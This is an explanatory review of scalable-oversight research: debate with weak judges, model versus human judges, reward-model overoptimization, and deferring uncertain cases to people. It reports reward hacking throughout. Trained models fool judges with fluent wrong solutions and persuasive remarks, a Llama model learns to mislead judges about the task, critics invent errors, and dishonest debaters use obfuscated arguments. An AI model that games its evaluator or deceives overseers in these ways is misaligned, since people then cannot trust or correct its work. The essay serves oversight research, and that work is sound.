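Being better at checking solutions than at finding them isn't enough to make a debater helpful. The debater had this advantage in all five pairings, but debate didn't help in two of them.

The critic's advantage over the judge better predicted which pairings gained, since a judge can't learn much from a critic that is no better at spotting errors. Elasky and colleagues compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the problem and solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that gained. In the two that didn't, it scored slightly below gpt-oss-20B and less than a point above Qwen3-4B.

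The judge also has to check what the critic writes. A review of transcripts measured how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. The three judges that gained from debate had worked through it in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82% with only a proposer and 31% when a critic was added. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them.

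Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more, or whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself. Five pairings are also very few to base such a rule on, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

The rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. For a single verdict, a developer could therefore save money by asking for only one critique. In the original idea of debate, the exchange of replies exposes lies. The critics here had no reason to lie, so rebuttals may matter more when a critic does.

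A correct verdict also doesn't show that the judge found the actual mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields in which experts marked the errors. Some of its arguments reach the right conclusion about a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. A judge that accepts such an argument gets full credit for its verdict, but it may do badly on harder problems, where a bad reason is less likely to lead to the right conclusion. Running critics and judges on these annotated solutions would show how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

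### The same test in mathematics

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate significantly beat consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight pairings. The comparison looks different when it includes a judge that sees the solution but no speech defending it.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
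|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse when the proposer defended its solution than when they saw the solution alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate only reversed this loss, so the judge would have done as well with no speeches. In the three successful pairings on code and ARC-AGI-2, judges did 15 to 19 points better with debate than with the solution alone, so debate did more there than reverse the loss.

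Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. Judges below it summarize the arguments instead of checking them, or make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try to check. The level must depend on the subject, since gpt-oss-20B did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in programming. The ability required also can't be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in eight by itself and benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of the programming problems and didn't benefit. Perhaps debate helped with the puzzles because a proposed grid is easy to compare with the examples once someone has pointed out where to look.

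The update expresses less confidence than the original paper that successful judges check the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, because critics tend to make mistakes on hard ones. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's view without checking it, which a judge can do even while writing out a calculation. In the original experiment, judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic's macro-F1, which fits that suspicion.

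If that is what happens, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge becomes necessary when the critic might be dishonest, and these experiments didn't include a dishonest critic. A commenter on the update made a similar objection, that without opponents that each try to win, the set-up is a more elaborate grader and doesn't test debate as an oversight method. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges that use both labels. The researchers replied with results for plain accuracy, on which the gains for the three successful pairings on code and ARC-AGI-2 were smaller but all still significant, at 7.6 to 10.9 points.

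### Letting the models settle the disagreement

If a weak judge can't follow a dispute, the stronger models could try to resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five rounds. In the new procedure, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then read the exchange and answered the question.

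The judges were right 62.1% of the time after a resolution, 57.0% after reading arguments that the two models wrote independently, and 49.2% after a debate. These figures are averages over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions. Random guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so on average the judges did no better than chance after a debate.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a disagreement between experts, which is lost when the experts agree.

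The weak judges did little judging, though. The experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge whose verdicts Jiang and colleagues tallied accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the experts agreed on the right answer. On the same questions, the better expert's first answer was right 64.6% of the time, so always using that answer would have been slightly more accurate than the whole procedure. But with one pair of models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, resolution was more accurate than the better expert, by 67.6% to 64.9%.

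Jiang and colleagues assume that the expert models are honest. Two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would offer little protection. The method may still help get better answers from trustworthy models, which is a different problem from finding out whether they are trustworthy.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on the statements about technology. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main result, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after each read one debate (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

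The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. That group started unusually low, while the other four started at 50% to 52%, so some of the rise might have happened if people had just guessed again. After the debate, 53 of 92 answers were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining the three experiments in which people answered the same question before and after reading a debate gives better evidence. Of those 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one, so accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain that large would be very unlikely by chance, but people were still wrong about four times in ten.

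The results for models vary widely. These are for judges without any special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

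Only GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from fairly good to no better than chance, so the debates led it to abandon many correct answers. Two other small models also lost accuracy, but not significantly.

Every large model in the table was far more accurate than the human judges after the debate, presumably because it had learned about Concorde and the other topics in training. People had much more room to improve, so their gains don't show that they judge these debates better. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or a false general belief, for example that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 60.1% and GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significantly, while GPT-5.2,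 Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of ten points is about the same as the gain for people in the combined figures.

However, instructing a model to believe something is a poor substitute for an actual belief. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, even if the arguments were persuasive. The statements also have weaknesses, since no expert in the subjects checked them. Even the "true" statement in the sample debate is loosely worded, because it refers to an existing market, while the debate's own dates put the American ban three years before Concorde's first commercial flight.

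Carro and colleagues also tested whether people apply what they learn from a debate to a related question. After the debate on American policy, for example, the judge might have to say whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), with a plausible range of 49% to 67%. Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs, showed no sign of a benefit. Its accuracy was 51.8% on the first question and 51.0% on the related one.

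### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). These panels existed only in the analysis, so no member knew what the others thought. When people did discuss the debate in a chat room, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Discussion with two language models moved it from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant, but the judges became more confident in both cases.

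Voting helped models less. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, half of which had a majority that held the false belief, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted one (p = 1.0 for both). Panels of seven did no better. Voting would be expected to help little when the judges are copies of the same model and most of them share an error.

Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022), mainly because panels that had started with a correct majority abandoned it. When the copies could discuss without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority, and members of a correct minority did so more often than members of a mistaken one. Feng and colleagues also found that discussion made model judges less reliable. The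 likely reasons they give are that a forceful speaker can persuade the group with a bad argument and that an early point, if others keep repeating it, can frame the rest of the discussion.

The exception was a panel of seven judges that used five different models and a range of demographic personas. Discussion raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The experiment changed the models and personas together, so it can't show which helped, but the mix of models is the more likely explanation because models differ in which facts they get right and wrong. A researcher who wants a panel should probably mix models and count their votes, though Carro and colleagues didn't test that combination.

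### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Three studies allow a direct check on whether results with model judges also hold for people.

| Study | People, before and after debate | Models, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues, main experiment | 41% → 58% | 85% → 79% (Claude Sonnet 4); 85% → 90% (GPT-5.2) |

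In the experiment with hidden stories, models were less accurate judges than people, but debate helped both more than consultancy did. The models could not know what happened in the story, so they were in much the same position as the people.

Rahman and colleagues found that people had an accuracy of 70.1% and model judges without special instructions had 69.8%. When they gave the models personas that copied the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants, accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human figure, even though the personas should have made the models better stand-ins for people. Similar average accuracy is also weak evidence that people and models are misled by the same arguments, because two judges can each be right 70% of the time and disagree on up to 60% of the debates. Comparing their verdicts on each debate would be a better check.

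For the statements about technology, the conclusion depends on the model. An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 would suggest that debate does harm, while one with GPT-5.2 would suggest that it helps. We would learn little from either experiment about people who don't know the answer at the start.

Model judges are reasonable for early experiments, such as choosing between versions of a protocol, provided that the judge can't already answer the questions and that several models give the same result. Testing how well a protocol works for human supervisors requires human judges, at least on a sample of the debates. Results from human judges don't establish that a system works when a model makes the final decision.

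For such a system, premise 5 holds only under certain conditions. The best evidence for it comes from pairings in which the critic was honest and better than the judge at spotting errors. A developer can measure the critic's advantage beforehand only on problems with known answers, but developers usually want a model judge for work without known answers.

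## Using a judge's score as a training reward

In most of the experiments so far, the judge scored essays and debate speeches that were already finished, so it had no influence on them. When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the scores affect what the model writes next, and the judge then scores texts it helped to produce. Premise 6 is that this training makes the model better at the task, not just better at getting high scores.

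### From a score to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a judge scores each one. The training program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make solutions that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Each step covers eight problems, and a run has 150 to 250 steps.

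Because the program subtracts the average, only differences between the scores of answers to the same question affect training. The harshness that made many judges look bad on essays is therefore harmless here if it is the same for every answer. Judge A from the earlier example, which scored every essay two points too low, would train a model just as well as a perfect judge. Judge B, which got the average right but ranked some essays in the wrong order, would sometimes reward the worse answer.

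A simpler way to use a judge is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks one to keep. The model doesn't change. Researchers often substitute best-of-n for training because it takes less compute and, like training, favours whatever the judge scores highly.

### The best of 16

Suppose that quality and the judge's score are jointly normal across a model's answers, with correlation r. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then

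q = r·s + √(1 − r²)·e

where q is the quality of an answer, s is its score and e is the part of quality that the score misses. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the average, on average. Picking the highest-scored of 16 answers therefore raises s by 1.77 and does nothing to e, so the expected gain in quality is 1.77r. With r = 0.8 the gain is 1.41 standard deviations, and with r = 0.3 it is 0.53.

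The gain grows slowly as the number of answers increases. With 1,000 answers, the highest score is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the gain at r = 0.8 is 2.59. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the selected texts goes to zero, but quality keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this case "benign". (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

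This simple picture describes some real systems well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth and trained small judges on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then measured how much the true score improved when a small judge picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons (R² of about 0.95 to 0.99). That square root rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

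They also proved that the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original. For best-of-16, K is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect judge achieves 1.77.

### A feature the model can change at will

The calculation changes if the judge overvalues something that the model can easily vary, such as padding. Suppose each unit of padding adds one standard deviation to the judge's score and lowers quality by c. Padding varies between answers with a standard deviation of t units, independently of everything else. If the correlation without padding is 0.8, the expected gain from picking the best of 16 is

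1.77 × (0.8 − ct²) / √(1 + t²)

| Spread of padding (t) | Gain if padding is harmless (c = 0) | Gain if each unit costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

The first row shows the result of testing the judge on texts by people who don't pad. Harmless padding shrinks the gain because the judge increasingly just picks the most padded answer. If padding does some harm, the gain disappears at a spread of 2, and beyond that the judge's top-scoring answer is worse than one picked at random.

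Best-of-16 can only choose among answers the model already writes, but training can make the model pad its answers a little more at every step. If each unit of padding takes 0.2 off the original gain of 1.41, seven units cancel nearly all of it, while the judge's score rises by another seven standard deviations.

A judge can also make rare but very large errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something that earns it a score five standard deviations above average, whatever its quality. This would lower the correlation on ordinary texts only from 0.80 to 0.79, and best-of-16 would still gain 1.39, because the 16 answers would seldom include such an answer. With 1,000 answers, the chance of including at least one is 63%, and the gain falls from 2.59 to 0.95. With 10,000, at least one is almost certain to appear and be selected, so the gain disappears.

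*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the judge's errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, then selecting ever more strictly for high scores leaves quality no better than average. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a measure whose errors follow a power law can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

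### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. (A reward model is a judge that returns only a number.) They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized answers against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score followed

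best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the judge. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Normally distributed errors in the judge's score can't explain the fall in quality, because with such errors quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to features like length, which may correlate with quality in the texts a judge learned from but not in much longer ones. Larger judges and more training data helped. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original version helped no more than stopping training early.

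Wang measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems, which have right and wrong answers. The table shows the results of training a model with half a billion parameters for 150 steps against each of seven judges. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge gave a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted | Solutions correct |
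|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Every judge accepted more solutions, but none made the model better. The best judge may not have caused the lack of improvement, because this model also didn't detectably improve when the reward came from the true answers. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5 points with true answers but didn't detectably improve with any judge.

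Testing a judge beforehand is still worthwhile. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges with higher AUCs tended to be fooled less by the end of training (rank correlation −0.69). But three judges with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.85 were fooled to quite different degrees, and even the best one went from accepting 16% of wrong solutions to 47%. The solutions that fooled the judges were mostly fluent and looked normal. In one, every step is correct until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

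### Equal agreement, opposite results

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. They taught small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on general requests to a chatbot, and treated the larger model's scores as the truth. On ordinary responses, a judge with 4 billion parameters that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss about as closely as one with 14 billion that didn't (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.88).

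Models trained against the non-reasoning judge got higher and higher scores from it, but eventually lower scores from gpt-oss. This happened with non-reasoning judges of every size, and providing rubrics written by gpt-oss didn't prevent it. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against the reasoning judge, its scores from both that judge and gpt-oss rose.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that the Llama model had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to mislead judges about what the task required. It also misled gpt-oss, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against this. It misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time and so placed a small model from 2024 above Gemini 2.5.

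The reasoning judge was trained on gpt-oss's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the written reasoning, agreement hardly changed (0.85), but models trained against the judge no longer got high scores from gpt-oss. Perhaps the small judge had learned gpt-oss's weaknesses along with its skill, so that both gave undeserved high scores to the same outputs.

This result weakens any study that treats a stronger model's judgments as the truth, including those by Gao and Aouad and their colleagues. A rising score from a stronger judge can mean that the texts are better or that they fool both judges. A jury of gpt-oss and GPT-4.1 would probably have approved the Llama model's responses, although Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that juries of several judges could make exploitation harder.

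### Repairing a judge during training

If a judge gets worse as the model's texts change, developers can update it on the new texts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports that this worked for two kinds of writing that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Another copy of each model acted as a proxy judge, a cheap substitute for an expert. The experts were also models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

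Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum possible from training and measured what share of them each cheaper method achieved.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy judge, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy judge with rubrics revised from expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
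| Proxy judge retrained on expert feedback | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

In the last method, the expert first graded several thousand texts and explained each grade, and the proxy judge learned to reproduce the explanations and scores. Every few hundred training steps, the expert graded a new batch of texts from the current model, and the proxy judge trained on those too. With 3,000 graded stories at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps, the model recovered about 80% of the achievable gain, using up to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training. For research plans, it recovered the full gain with a tenth of the grades.

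The fresh batches matter because of how training works. To a first approximation, one step changes the average expert score in proportion to

E[A·R]

where A is the proxy judge's score for a text minus its average for that task, R is the expert's score, and E is the average over texts the model writes at that moment. The product depends on how well the two judges agree about current texts, and Ye and Benton found that this agreement fell as training went on. A correlation measured on last month's texts, or on student essays, therefore says little about whether the next step will help.

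The expert's explanations also mattered. A proxy judge that learned only from the scores failed within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most expensive version. One that learned only from the explanations did as well as one that learned from both. If this holds for human experts, those who help train a judge should spend their time writing explanations instead of choosing scores.

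Gao and colleagues had predicted some benefit from this kind of repair. Their formula for reinforcement learning implies that the true score ends up βd ln k higher if training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new judge trained on fresh feedback at each stage. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages.

Ye and Benton's experts are AI models, so they can be fooled, as Liu and colleagues showed, and a proxy judge that imitates such an expert closely will be fooled in the same way. Training directly on the expert's scores also eventually made the texts too similar, so Ye and Benton had to stop it by hand. Human experts should be harder to fool with tricks aimed at models, though several thousand grades with written reasons would be expensive. The judge of philosophical arguments trained on LMCA learned from human ratings, but no published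 work has used it as a reward.

### Training with an opponent

Debate offers a different fix by rewarding a second model for pointing out what is wrong. It was originally meant for this, but most of the experiments described so far used it only to help a judge reach a verdict.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate a copy of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. There was no such improvement when they trained a lone consultant to persuade the same judge. However, the researchers assigned the answers, so the model could learn to argue better but not to give better answers.

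In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate leads to better answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on a model judge's scores.) They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge never saw these answers. It was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

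In the debate version, training worked as follows:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a short critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solution's reward is the share of favourable verdicts, and the critique's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts are favourable, the solution gets 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

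The first comparison left out the critique, so the reward came from the judge alone. The second replaced the judge with a program that checked answers against the true ones. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked than on the small, two-point improvement. With the judge alone, accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising. The model learned to write remarks meant to sway the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key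 can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that prevents a later decline is worth more than the two points suggest.

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critique, the solver fooled this weaker judge faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it raised accuracy further, almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique. The reply did not help the normal judge.

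They also tried remedies without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions at once made results worse, because the judge chose between them on grounds other than correctness. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak, and accuracy then fell quickly.

### Holding back the critic

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper of the same title. The main runs therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and deducted points for going over. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless something restricts them.

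Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless training includes something to prevent that. The experiments described here fit this hypothesis, although no experiment could test every judge.

A 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct ones, because it was rewarded only for rejections. With the weakened judge, it invented errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because the developer keeps only the first solution and discards the critique. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts.

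That defence works if false criticism hurts right and wrong solutions about equally. Suppose false criticism leads the judge to approve only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is then mistaken about most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the model still learns to solve problems. A 2026 experiment by another team seems to have worked this way. Its critic learned to condemn solutions without good reason and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the solutions became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of that team's easier problems and that the team had restricted the model's reasoning, so the experiment was quite different from normal training.

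The defence fails if the critic's tricks work better against some correct solutions than against wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also found it hard to train a useful critic. When they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection to imitate debate training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. On programming problems, picking the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect, and selecting the critic's most damaging critiques had no measurable further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, report that untrained critics did no better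 than the judge alone in preliminary runs. Both results could be right, because a few rounds of selection may not be enough to defeat a fixed critic, whereas a long training run gives the model time to learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main test also had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

Some forms of debate work poorly for training models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied games in which one model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. In theory the rewards favour honest play, but the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful.

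### Beyond mathematics

The best evidence for debate training comes from problems with a single correct answer, where a critic can point to a wrong sum and the judge can redo it. A critic of a short story or a research plan can nearly always find something to object to, and the judge can't check the objection by calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in such work. However, the mathematics results may understate how well debate works, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Spotting a flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough, and the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself.

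Premise 6 therefore fails in both mathematics and open-ended writing when a fixed judge works alone. A critic or regular expert feedback can keep the reward useful for longer, but nobody has shown this for essays or research using human experts' judgments as the standard. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks with a stronger model in place of the missing answer key. Given what happened to gpt-oss and GPT-4.1, people would also have to read a sample of the final texts.

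## What transfer failures mean for the design of oversight

Transfer failures affect some forms of oversight more than others. If a judge's score alone decides what a model learns, any weakness the judge has on the new task directly affects training. A judge that only has to check one disputed step, or that can hand a hard case to a person, may still be useful even if it is a poor judge of the whole.

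### Four designs compared

In the simplest design, a judge scores the work alone, so it has to be able to tell good work from bad on the target task. Regular expert correction during training makes this design less risky, but only if experts can rate the work.

Adding a critic changes the judge's job from finding a flaw to checking one the critic has pointed out. This helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors. Developers can also make the job easier with rules about what counts as support. In their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. The judge then doesn't need to know the literature or notice an invented theorem, although it will reject some correct solutions.

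When debate is used in training, the judge has to settle whatever disputes the trained debaters bring to it. These may be small and easy, which was the hope in the original proposal. But the judge's decisions determine the debaters' rewards, so the debaters can also learn which questions it gets wrong.

A judge can also decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people. This can work even if the judge is inaccurate on the new task, as long as it is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose a judge makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and people review the 200 verdicts with the lowest confidence. If these include 60 of the errors and people correct 90% of them, 46 errors remain, including 40 in verdicts that nobody reviewed.

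| Design | What has to hold on the new task | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge can tell good work from bad unaided | All of the judge's errors |
| Judge with a critic | The critic finds real flaws and the judge can check them | Flaws that the critic misses or the judge wrongly dismisses |
| Debate in training | The judge can settle the disputes that trained debaters produce | Errors that a debater can steer the dispute towards |
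| Uncertain cases go to people | The judge is unsure when it is wrong, and people catch its mistakes | Confident errors, and any that people miss |

The evidence on passing cases to people is mixed. In a small test in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), one system sent both of its wrong decisions to human review, while two simpler systems made five and six errors without warning. A system that sent every decision to review would also make no errors without warning, so the share of correct decisions sent to review matters too.

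In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three stronger language models judged 83 cases on which a cheap judge had been confident and wrong, and their median verdict repeated the mistake in 82 of them. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, since the models agreed so consistently. If the labels are right, neither a confidence threshold nor review by a stronger model would have caught those 82 errors. Statistical guarantees don't solve the problem either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that they cover only new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

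Human review needs testing as well. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. A developer could test its reviewers in the same way by slipping wrong verdicts into the review queue. According to *AI blind spot* (2026), Monash University's report on the experiment, people tend to assume that human oversight works instead of testing it.

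### What debate theory assumes about the judge

Debate has the most developed theory of the four designs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a question into parts so that at least one part is false but neither side can find it. For example, suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and loses.

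Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent a different job:

1. A model called the prover answers the question and supports the answer with several subclaims.
2. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for a human judge, whose answer settles the final reward.

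If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover gains little because it will usually pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is nearly right.

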